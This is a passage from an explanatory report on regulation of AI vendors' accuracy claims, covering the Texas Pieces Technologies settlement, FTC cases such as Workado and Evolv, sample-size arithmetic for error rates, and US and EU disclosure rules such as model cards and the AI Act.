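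State law can work similarly. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* points out that Texas applied its Deceptive Trade Practices Act to Pieces Technologies even though the company had marketed and supplied its software to other businesses. The patients whose records the software summarised had not bought anything from Pieces, but they still had an interest in whether the hospital's information was true. The attorney general could act in the public interest without waiting for a hospital to complain.

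### The Pieces settlement

Pieces has also claimed rates other than 1 per 100,000. In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) said its software had written a million summaries for more than 72,000 hospital patients, with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%. It also said that it guaranteed its low rate by contract and was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries.

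A later Dallas Innovates article, *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems*, gives the rate as "under 0.001%", a hundred times lower. The product may have improved that much, since Pieces had said its error rate was falling rapidly. But the August release also expressed the rate as "<.001", a proportion equal to 0.1%, and adding a percent sign to that number would understate the error rate by a factor of 100.

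A million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 per patient, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean up to one severe error for every 72 patients, while 0.001% would mean at most one for every 7,200. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Across 5.4 million summaries, there would be up to 5,400 severe errors at the 0.1% rate and up to 54 at 0.001%.

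Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the settlement on September 18, 2024. According to his office's press release, at least four hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The office accused the company of "false and misleading statements" about accuracy and safety, but was more cautious about the company's numbers, saying they were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals. It did not publish a corrected rate.

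Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the press release misrepresented the agreement. In the statement that Alder printed, the company said the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates. If so, Paxton's office publicly accused Pieces of more than the agreement covered. Still, a hospital would reasonably consider the rate of severe errors to be information about safety.

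The agreement, called an assurance of voluntary compliance, lasts five years, and Pieces could ask to end it after one. As Healthcare Dive describes the terms, Pieces must:

- define any accuracy measure it uses in marketing, and explain how it calculated the figure;
- tell current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products;
- inform its directors and employees of the order, and submit to compliance monitoring.

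According to the attorney general's release, Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products. This is the most useful term for deployment risk because it concerns what staff do with a summary. The first term applies only if Pieces advertises a figure, so the company could comply by not advertising one.

Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). If a court had counted each of the four hospitals as one violation, the maximum would have been $40,000. Pieces announced $25 million in new funding about a week before the settlement. Smarter Technologies, a health care automation company, announced that it had bought Pieces in September 2025. The case evidently did not put Pieces out of business, and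 the public evidence does not clearly show that it should have.

### How many notes such a claim needs

Suppose reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate is p, and errors occur independently, the probability of that clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a vendor needs a sample large enough that a rate of p would produce a clean result no more than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

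n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. For a rate of 1 per 100,000, n is about 300,000.

| Claimed rate of severe errors | Summaries to check, with no severe error found | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 100 |
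| Under 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Under 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100,000 |

If reviewers find one severe error in the sample, the number of summaries needed to support a claimed rate of 1 per 100,000 rises to about 474,000. If they find two, it rises to about 630,000. A vendor could easily fail the test even if its claim is true. If the real rate were 1 in 200,000, half of what the vendor claimed, reviewers would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one severe error in 300,000 summaries. To be fairly sure of passing, a vendor needs a real error rate much lower than the one it claims.

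A small study can't verify an error rate as low as the one Pieces advertised. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a hospital trial in which physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm and none as likely to cause severe harm or death. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three it rules out only severe error rates above about 3%, which is 3,000 times the advertised rate.

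Pieces produced enough summaries to collect the evidence. In 2023 it was generating about 143,000 a month, so it would have had 300,000 in a little over two months. Checking them at the $2 per review assumed earlier would cost $600,000. Using physicians would cost several times more, but a company that had just raised $25 million could have afforded much of the work. A single hospital producing 200,000 summaries a year would need 18 months to reach 300,000, and the vendor might have changed the software by then.

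The company used a cheaper method. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces selected summaries at random, had a second, "adversarial" AI check them against the medical record for possible severe hallucinations, and sent the flagged summaries to a physician. Any severe error the second AI missed would therefore not reach the physician or be counted.

For example, suppose a vendor screens a million summaries, of which 100 contain a severe error. The screening AI flags eight of the 100, and a physician confirms all eight. The vendor can report 0.8 severe errors per 100,000 summaries, although the true rate is 10. The reported rate is too low by a factor of more than 12, even though every confirmed error is real and the arithmetic is correct. If physicians then checked 5,000 of the unflagged summaries, they would have about a 63% chance of finding none of the other 92 severe errors.

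The method could still support a very low rate if the vendor knew what share of errors the screening AI missed. To find out, the vendor could plant severe errors in a few hundred summaries and count how many the AI flags. If the AI caught 90% of them, dividing the measured rate by 0.9 would give a decent estimate. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the estimate would probably be somewhat low, but it would be far better than assuming that the AI catches everything.

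### What counts as severe

Someone must define a severe error before a sample of any size can settle the rate. Abridge, another company that sells AI for clinical documentation, classifies an unsupported statement as "major" if most clinicians would agree that, if left uncorrected, it would most likely worsen care or have a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. A vendor could instead count only errors likely to get past the staff and reach the patient.

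Suppose 300,000 summaries contain 30 that give a dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and a pharmacist would catch all 30. The rate of severe errors is 1 in 10,000 if "severe" means dangerous when left uncorrected, but zero if it means likely to reach the patient. Under the second definition, the vendor can truthfully advertise a rate below 1 in 100,000, but that rate depends on the pharmacist's checks. A hospital that checks less carefully because of the advertised rate would remove the safeguard that made it true.

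Abridge also says that subtle errors are worse, and that easily recognised ones may be less severe. This is a sensible way for a company to decide what to fix first. But basing an advertised rate on it creates the same problem, because how easily someone recognises an error depends on who is reading and how much time they have.

A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill someone, even though it may contain no false statement and so no hallucination. In the hospital trial that epocrates describes, missing details remained the main concern. A hospital comparing vendors therefore needs to know whether the advertised rate includes omissions, whether it is measured per summary or per statement, and who judged the severity.

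Requiring Pieces to publish its definitions was therefore a reasonable remedy. It was probably more useful to hospitals than a fine, as long as Pieces keeps publishing figures and hospitals read the definitions.

### Federal cases

The FTC has brought several cases over claims about what AI products can do. In four of them, the customers included schools, companies or people using the product for work.

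| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, 2024 | Its scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Scanners missed weapons and flagged harmless items | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision, 2024 | Its face recognition has no gender or racial bias | The company lacked adequate evidence | No claims about accuracy or bias without reliable tests |
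| Workado, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text is 98.3% accurate | The best result on non-academic text was 74.5% | No claims without reliable evidence; notice to customers; compliance reports |
| Cox Media Group, 2026 | Its AI uses conversations near smart devices to target advertisements | The service did not work as advertised | $930,000 |

Evolv sells AI security scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues. According to the FTC's complaint, in October 2022 a student got a seven-inch knife past the scanners at a school and stabbed another student. Evolv had promised both high sensitivity and few false alarms. A more sensitive setting usually catches more knives but also stops more people carrying laptops, so buyers should ask for the rates of missed weapons and false alarms at the same setting. Schools' right to cancel was valuable because contracts ran for several years, and a school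 that distrusted its scanners would otherwise have had to keep paying for them.

IntelliVision's claim that its face recognition had no racial or gender bias was harder to support than an ordinary accuracy figure, because it required measuring error rates for each group, with enough people in every group to reveal a difference. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had advertised training on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people.

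The Workado case most clearly shows the problem of unsubstantiated claims. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company charged $49 a month for a service marketed as detecting AI-written text. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and released it online for free. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it performed very well on similar text. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy claim from the students' results and, without running its own tests, advertised the service for marketing copy and for text from other AI systems such as Claude and Bard.

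The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it correctly identified only 53.2% of AI-written text. Workado's evidence therefore contradicted its advertisement. The FTC holds that a vendor who repeats a model developer's scores needs evidence for the use it is advertising.

Accounts of the case differ on the tested figure, partly because of the FTC's own press release. The release gives 53% as the model's accuracy on general-purpose content, but in the complaint that number is the sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts the model correctly identified. If the 53.2% sensitivity and the 74.5% overall accuracy come from the same test, and half the texts were AI-written, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human-written ones, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%.

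On that assumption, the FTC's comparison with a coin toss is right for some customers and wrong for others. A marketer checking whether AI-written copy will pass as human gets a false all-clear nearly half the time. If an editor uses the detector to reject AI-written articles, and 10% of submissions are AI-written, it correctly flags about 5.3% of all submissions and wrongly flags 3.8%. About four in ten flagged articles are therefore human-written, which the editor could not have worked out from the advertised 98.3% or the press release's 53%.

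Cox Media Group pitched advertisers a service called Active Listening, which it said used AI and conversations near phones and other smart devices to identify likely customers. Advertisers could hardly check this claim, because they see only how well their advertisements work. The FTC issued its final orders in August 2026, and this was the only one of the four cases to end in a payment.

The FTC rarely obtains money in such cases, partly because it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could not obtain refunds under the provision it had mostly relied on. An order makes later violations more expensive. After the FTC gave final approval to the Workado order, each violation of it could cost the company up to $53,088.

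### Why the FTC withdrew its Rytr order

In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order it had issued a year earlier against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The original complaint alleged that a tool Rytr formerly offered for writing customer reviews could produce detailed reviews unrelated to the user's input. The commission, with a new majority, concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It was acting on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required the agency to review earlier orders of this kind.

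The FTC had accused Rytr of supplying a tool that other people could use to deceive, not of exaggerating how well its software worked. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented when the commission first brought the case, chaired the agency when it withdrew the order. He was also chairman when the commission voted 3–0 to bring the Workado case. The Rytr withdrawal therefore gives vendors little reason to think the FTC has stopped policing false capability claims, such as false accuracy figures.

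### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that mostly concerns AI companies that steer a model away from the answer it would otherwise give. The commission approved the draft 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). An executive order had directed the agency to explain how section 5 applies when state law leads developers to alter their models' outputs, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

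AI companies have for years marketed their products as tools that give the best and most reliable answer that technology and resources allow, and the draft quotes their advertisements to show this. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarises the resulting argument that a company may have deceived users if it made that promise, even by implication, and then steered its model away from a correct answer without telling them.

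Companies could avoid the problem through disclosure, but they would have to tell users repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that the system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for and expect, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026). One line in the terms of service would presumably not be enough.

Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the FTC's draft attributes hallucinations to limits of technology and resources, not to design decisions, and says that they do not raise section 5 concerns by themselves. This would have done little to help Pieces, because Texas objected to the hallucination rate the company advertised, and a false rate is a misrepresentation even if the errors behind it are innocent.

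For hospitals, the statement would matter most where a vendor adjusts a product's output without disclosing it. For example, a vendor might lower the alert threshold for one group of patients so that the tool misses the same share of sick patients in every group. If this made the tool less accurate overall, the FTC could argue that the vendor should have said so. A hospital would find that information useful whether or not it agreed with the adjustment.

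The dispute is mostly about state law. The draft singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the FTC thinks may push companies to make their outputs less accurate to avoid liability for results that differ between groups. The FTC (2026) says federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. Supporters of the proposal argue that companies need one clear national framework with light burdens instead of fifty conflicting ones. They also make a good point that a user who asks for a model's best answer and receives a deliberately altered one has been misled, whatever the motive.

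One objection is that the draft treats the meaning of "accurate" as obvious. Epic trained its first sepsis model on billing codes, which tend to miss the cases that clinicians overlook. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group of patients, and a vendor raises that group's scores to compensate, the model would detect more of the patients who are actually sick but look less accurate when measured against the billing codes. A rule against suppressing accuracy could discourage that correction, although a vendor with good evidence could argue that the change made the product more accurate.

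Another objection is that courts, not the FTC, have the final word on whether federal law displaces state law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Federal law and Colorado's law also do not obviously conflict if a company can obey Colorado's and satisfy the FTC by telling users what it has done. The FTC's draft, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may avert deception.

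The statement was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 31, 2026. Adopting it would leave the older rules on accuracy claims in place. Nothing in it suggests that Texas would be unable to bring the Pieces case again, because a state law against false advertising requires the same thing as section 5.

### The limits of enforcement

Enforcement usually arrives after customers have relied on the claim. Workado advertised its accuracy from November 2022 until June 2024, and the FTC announced its case in April 2025. Pieces had already supplied millions of summaries when Texas settled with the company. The FTC keeps most substantiation inquiries private until they are complete, so a hospital may sign a contract without knowing that the agency is asking the vendor for evidence to support its claims.

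Settlements also do not establish how accurate a product is, which is what buyers most need to know. Companies that settle with the FTC normally neither admit nor deny the allegations. The Pieces settlement did not establish the software's true error rate, so a hospital that already uses it is no better able to decide how many summaries to check. Workado's customers did get a tested figure, but only because the Norwegian students had published one.

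These cases suggest that regulators are more likely to challenge claims that are easy to disprove. The Workado case was easy to prove because the contradicting results were already online. A claim of one severe error in 100,000 hospital summaries is hard to disprove, and the evidence is in confidential patient records. Regulators can ask the vendor to substantiate the figure, but they first need a reason to suspect it. Of the cases described here, only Pieces involved software for patient care, and a state brought it, not the FTC.

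Nobody has measured whether these cases make other vendors more careful. The direct costs are small. A vendor that expects no fine for a first violation mainly has to fear legal fees, bad publicity and lost sales. Those may be enough to deter a company that sells to a few dozen cautious health systems, but they are less likely to deter one that sells $49 subscriptions online. A researcher could look for an effect by checking whether vendors' published error rates came with definitions and methods more often after September 2024 than before.

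Such a study might also find that vendors had removed some rates. A vendor can protect itself from a charge of false advertising by testing its product properly or by taking the number off its website. Removing the number is cheaper, and it is usually legal because the FTC's 1983 statement accepts that leaving out information is not always deceptive, even when buyers would benefit from having it. A hospital would then have no figure to question or use in planning, unless another rule requires the vendor to publish one, for instance in a model card.

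## Rules that make vendors disclose performance

False advertising law mostly leaves vendors free to publish no performance figures. If an old argument in economics is right, few would use this freedom, because vendors with good products will publish their results unprompted and buyers will take silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

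Suppose five vendors sell tools that detect the same condition, and the tools miss 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of cases. Buyers know these rates but not which vendor has which. If every vendor stays silent, buyers expect any given tool to miss 30%, so the two best vendors gain by publishing their rates. Buyers then expect the three silent tools to miss 40% on average, so the vendor that misses 30% publishes too. The remaining two average 45%, so the vendor that misses 40% also publishes. Buyers can now work out that the last tool misses 50%, so they would learn nothing more from a disclosure rule.

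The argument assumes that every vendor knows its own miss rate and that buyers are aware of this. It also assumes that publishing costs nothing, that vendors cannot lie, and that they all measure misses the same way. Finally, it assumes that buyers notice when a figure is missing and think less of the product because of it.

AI vendors often don't know how well their products work, especially when they build on another company's model. Suppose there are ten vendors, two at each miss rate of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and only one of each pair has tested its product. Buyers can't distinguish a vendor that has no result from one that is hiding a bad one. The vendors that know they miss 10%, 20% or 30% still publish. But the other seven products miss about 34% on average, so the vendors that know they miss 40% or 50% are better off not publishing.

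The other assumptions are also doubtful, because testing costs money and the law makes lying risky but lets vendors choose which true figures to publish. Studies of Epic's second sepsis model reported AUCs from 0.53 to 0.94, depending on where and how the researchers scored it. A difference between two vendors' AUCs may therefore be mostly due to how each product was tested.

Some buyers treat a vendor's silence about performance as a reason not to buy. One IT director, for example, turned down a product when its vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". But in the simulated market that Erlei and colleagues built, people with no information about quality used AI too much when most of the systems were bad.

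### What vendors wrote on the FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors 23 open-ended questions on its AI FactSheet, including how they measure performance and what results they get. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms. This should favour voluntary disclosure, because every vendor gets the same questions and buyers can see which ones a vendor has not answered.

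For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Blaine Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 forms getting the top mark. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark for answers such as "tens of thousands of images".

Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 referred to a performance measure. The remaining 18 forms gave results, but none came from a test on public data, and vendors typically described their own test data only as "internal" or "proprietary".

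If buyers interpreted silence as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, they would have concluded that these 21 vendors' products were among the worst available, and most of the vendors would have had good reason to answer. The vendors evidently did not expect buyers to react that way. Vendors in the market as a whole may disclose less than those in this sample, which excludes companies that refused to fill in the form. But vendors must submit a form to join the coalition, so some may have written as little as they could.

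Many vendors treated the form as marketing. The registry may be where a city first encounters a product, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Another, asked about performance, reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reports. Some buyers encouraged this approach. A finance specialist at a small city said they wanted to know only how the AI solved the problem, not the technical details of how it worked.

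Vendors also worried about public records laws, which can oblige a government to release what a company has sent it. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act, and added that the answers could go straight to a competitor. Vendors most wanted to protect their prompts, fine-tuning methods and internal rules of thumb. This concern reasonably explains thin answers about how a product works, but it is a weaker explanation for missing results, because a competitor can't copy a product from its error rate, though it could use a bad one in its sales pitch.

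Vendors that build on models such as GPT-4 also said that they cannot describe training data they have never seen. This reason, too, explains the answers on training data better than it explains the missing results, because a company without access to that data can still run its finished product on a few hundred real cases and count the mistakes.

Some vendors agreed with the economists that openness benefits vendors. One said that in state and local government, "the more you share", the better the opportunities. Most supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would set their products apart. But both vendors and agencies acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers, so vendors benefit less from giving them.

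Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a city could ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software. This is sensible advice for a city with staff who can ask such questions, but a small city may have none, and standard forms were supposed to help buyers without such staff.

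A legal requirement would remove some of the vendors' objections, because a company loses less by publishing its error rate if its rivals have to publish theirs. But a requirement to answer open-ended questions would probably produce many of the same answers, because a vendor could comply by writing "high accuracy".

### The US model card rule

The US government tried a more specific requirement for hospital software. ONC runs a voluntary certification programme for health record products, and nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified ones, according to the California Department of Justice (2026). The HTI-1 rule added model cards to the conditions for certification. Developers had to comply from December 31, 2024 (JD Supra, *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*).

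The rule covered predictive tools, which HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines as technology that supports decisions with algorithms or models that learn relationships from data. A sepsis alert is a typical example. For each tool that it supplied, a developer had to show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

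- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs;
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

These fields were much harder to answer with a slogan than the FactSheet's questions. A developer could mark some of them as unavailable, including those on external validation, but had to do so visibly. A hospital could then see that a sepsis tool had no results from outside the data used to build it. The argument for disclosure requires buyers to be able to do something close to this.

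The rule had two large gaps. It did not require anyone outside the company to check the figures, and it applied only to tools that developers of certified software supplied with their products. A start-up that sold a hospital a separate tool did not have to provide a card. Richwine and colleagues found that most hospitals that use generative AI have tools from such outside developers.

### ONC's case against its own rule

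ONC proposed dropping the cards in December 2025, less than a year after they became compulsory. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified one attribute. It also had no evidence that the cards had led hospitals to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

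ONC also said that the benefits it had expected from the rule were not appearing. When it adopted the rule, it had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. Developers of certified software complained that other technology companies selling similar AI did not have to follow the same rules, and ONC admitted that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. Finally, ONC argued that the requirements held back innovation and that removing them would comply with a January 2025 executive order on AI.

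The statement about clinicians deserves some caution because it comes from the EHR Association, whose members sell health record software and had to write the cards. The association's letter, which ONC cited, is also dated April 2025, less than four months after the requirement began. The statement may still be right, since a nurse answering an alert is unlikely to stop and read about training data.

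But according to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that the most important readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams, not nurses. A card can protect patients without any clinician opening it if a committee reads it and decides not to buy the tool.

The lack of public evidence also means less than it seems to, because a committee that rejects a product over its model card has little reason to say so publicly. ONC already publishes a survey of how hospitals evaluate predictive AI and could have used it to ask whether they read the cards.

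ONC's doubts about the benefits have more support. Eight months after the cards became mandatory, many organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model instead of its more accurate successor. Switching takes work, but if hospitals were slow to abandon the field's most heavily criticised model, better descriptions of lesser-known models might not have changed many decisions either.

### Objections and the final rule

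California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the repeal in a February 2026 letter. His office had been asking hospitals since August 2022 about bias in the decision tools they bought. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that vendors kept important information behind "proprietary walls". Bonta argued that if hospitals found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. He cited the Pieces settlement as an example of the misleading claims hospitals face.

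Bonta also argued that the cards helped hospitals comply with Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by health care providers. Its regulations require providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use variables such as race, sex or age. Without a card, a hospital has to get that information from the vendor some other way.

The California Department of Justice cited the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a partnership of health systems, technology companies and others, as evidence that hospitals wanted the cards. In a March 2025 survey of CHAI's members, about 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But members of a group devoted to responsible AI would be expected to say so, and some of them were not hospitals. CHAI's own voluntary model card is better evidence because 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente,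 used it. This shows that some large buyers found cards worth having, but not how often a card changed a decision.

Neither ONC nor California knew how many hospitals had used a card when choosing a tool or deciding how closely to supervise it. ONC took the lack of evidence as a reason to stop, while California thought hospitals' need for information was a reason to continue. Because the rule was so recent, it would have been better to collect the evidence first. A researcher could still ask hospitals, before the committee members forget, which tools they rejected or restricted after reading a card.

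ONC released the HTI-5 final rule on October 26, 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the rule removed 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says the changes are generally meant to reduce the burden on developers so that they have more time for health care providers' specific needs. ONC also expects lower barriers to certification to bring in more competitors and give providers more choice.

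Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC, in discussing the cards themselves, repeated its point about clinicians, said that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and left the safety of algorithms to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But many decision tools built into health record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and no federal rule will require a statement of their accuracy.

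The rule takes effect 60 days after publication. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives the date as December 28, 2026, though a few provisions take effect on January 1, 2027. By then, the cards will have been compulsory for almost exactly two years.

The government expects the rule to save about $1.55 billion across all the criteria it removed or revised, including the cards. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

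ONC had also proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, but it kept them after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that health care providers had warned they would otherwise have to verify these features themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract.

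Much the same is true of accuracy figures. A rural hospital that cannot persuade a vendor to add a security feature is unlikely to persuade it to share its validation results, and the hospitals with the lowest margins are also less likely to test a model themselves. But unlike encryption, which protects a hospital even if its staff have never heard of it, a model card has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. That difference may justify part of ONC's decision.

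### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

European law pairs disclosure with a duty to act on what is disclosed. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The instructions must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must give the system's performance for the groups of people on whom the deployer will use it.

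Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy and also requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy for its purpose and perform consistently throughout its life. A system that falls short of that level does not comply, even if the provider declares its accuracy honestly. The Act gives no number for "appropriate" and does not require a sample size or a margin of error. Technical standards may fill in some of this detail.

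Deployers must follow the instructions for a high-risk system. If the provider of a sepsis tool states in the instructions that it is unreliable in the first hour of a hospital stay, a hospital that relies on it during that hour may be breaking the law. This gives hospital staff a strong reason to read the instructions, which they did not have with the American cards. It also gives providers a reason to list every limitation they can think of, so that a later failure looks like the hospital's fault. Staff could then miss the few important warnings in a list of 60.

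These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Software that only drafts or summarises notes may not count as high-risk. Until providers start publishing their instructions, nobody can tell whether the instructions will contain results or the kind of language that Kuehnert and colleagues found on the FactSheet.

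| | Who has to disclose | What they disclose about performance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | Vendors that want to join the coalition, or whose customers ask | Answers to open-ended questions | In use |
| US model cards | Developers of certified health record software, for the predictive tools they supply | Set fields on validation and results | Ends December 28, 2026 |
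| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, its metrics, and what could change it | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| CHAI model card | Nobody, unless a customer insists | A standard card | In use; 36 health systems in 2025 |

American hospitals will now depend mainly on voluntary cards like CHAI's. Kaiser Permanente buys enough software to insist on one, and a vendor that has written a card for Kaiser can send the same document to a rural hospital at almost no cost. Small buyers may therefore benefit from large buyers' demands if they ask for the same cards. They could also ask vendors that sell high-risk systems in Europe for the instructions that EU law will require.

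But vendors with poor performance results, or none, are the least likely to publish a voluntary card, and theirs are the products for which hospitals most need one. These vendors can sell to hospitals that don't ask about performance, so they have no reason to raise the subject.

### What a useful disclosure contains

A useful disclosure lets a deployer estimate how often and in what way the product will fail in a particular setting. Seven pieces of information provide most of what the deployer needs for that estimate.

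The outcome definition is probably the most important thing for a vendor to disclose. A 2019 study in *Science*, which the California Department of Justice describes in its letter, found that a widely used algorithm for selecting patients who would need extra care used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were, however well it predicted cost. A hospital would have had a chance to notice the problem if the card had stated "outcome: health care costs", but not if it had stated "identifies high-risk patients: 90% accurate".

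The population matters because a model can do well on one group of patients and badly on another, as Epic's did. Naming the source of the data isn't enough. One vendor on the FactSheet wrote that it had trained its permit-review tool on past project files from municipal permitting departments. That was a better answer than most, but the vendor did not name the municipalities, so a small town cannot tell whether those files resemble its own.

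Sample size and uncertainty should be reported together. A product that gets 18 out of 20 answers right and one that gets 540 out of 600 right both have an accuracy of 90%. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from 70% to 97% for the small test and from 87% to 92% for the large one. A city might accept a product that errs one time in eight and reject one that errs three times in ten, but it couldn't tell from the small test which it was buying.

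Failure cases show which tasks to leave to staff. The product version, settings and test date let a buyer check that the vendor tested the product it is now selling. The buyer also needs to know who ran the test, who paid for it and who judged the answers, because each may have had an interest in the result.

One of the vendors in the FactSheet study claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The claim gives a number and admits that the vendor did its own testing, which already makes it better than most, but it leaves out everything else. If the product were a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services, a full version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

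> Version 4.2, at its default settings, answered 540 of 600 questions correctly (90%; 95% confidence interval 87% to 92%). We drew the questions at random from those that residents of three Ohio cities sent to their city websites, in English or Spanish, in March 2026. We paid city employees to judge the answers in May. They counted an answer as correct if it contained nothing false and left out nothing the resident needed to act. Of the 60 wrong answers, 22 gave an outdated fee or deadline, and nine told residents they did not qualify for a benefit when they did. In Spanish, 62 of 80 answers were correct (78%; 67% to 85%). We have not tested other languages or rural counties.

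The headline accuracy figure is still 90%, but a city can now plan with it. If residents send 2,000 questions a month, the chatbot will give about 200 wrong answers, and about 30 will wrongly turn someone away from a benefit. A city that finds this unacceptable could have staff answer all eligibility questions and let the chatbot handle the rest. It could also delay offering the service in Spanish. A rural county would learn that the result may not apply to it.

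Once it had done the test, the vendor could have written this statement in an afternoon. The test is a modest expense, since judging 600 answers at five minutes each takes 50 hours. If a vendor finds that too expensive for a product it sells to city governments, a buyer can fairly conclude that the vendor does not know its own error rate.

The statement is also short enough for a committee member to read in a minute, and they could then consult the longer card for any questions. ONC complained that its cards were too much for busy readers, and 31 attributes for every tool is a lot to read.

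## Contracts and liability when a claim proves false

A hospital that loses money because it believed a false accuracy figure can try to recover the loss from the vendor. In the United States, its chances depend mostly on whether the figure became part of the contract and on the contract's terms on damages. An injured patient has no contract with the vendor and needs a different kind of legal claim.

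### When an accuracy figure is a warranty

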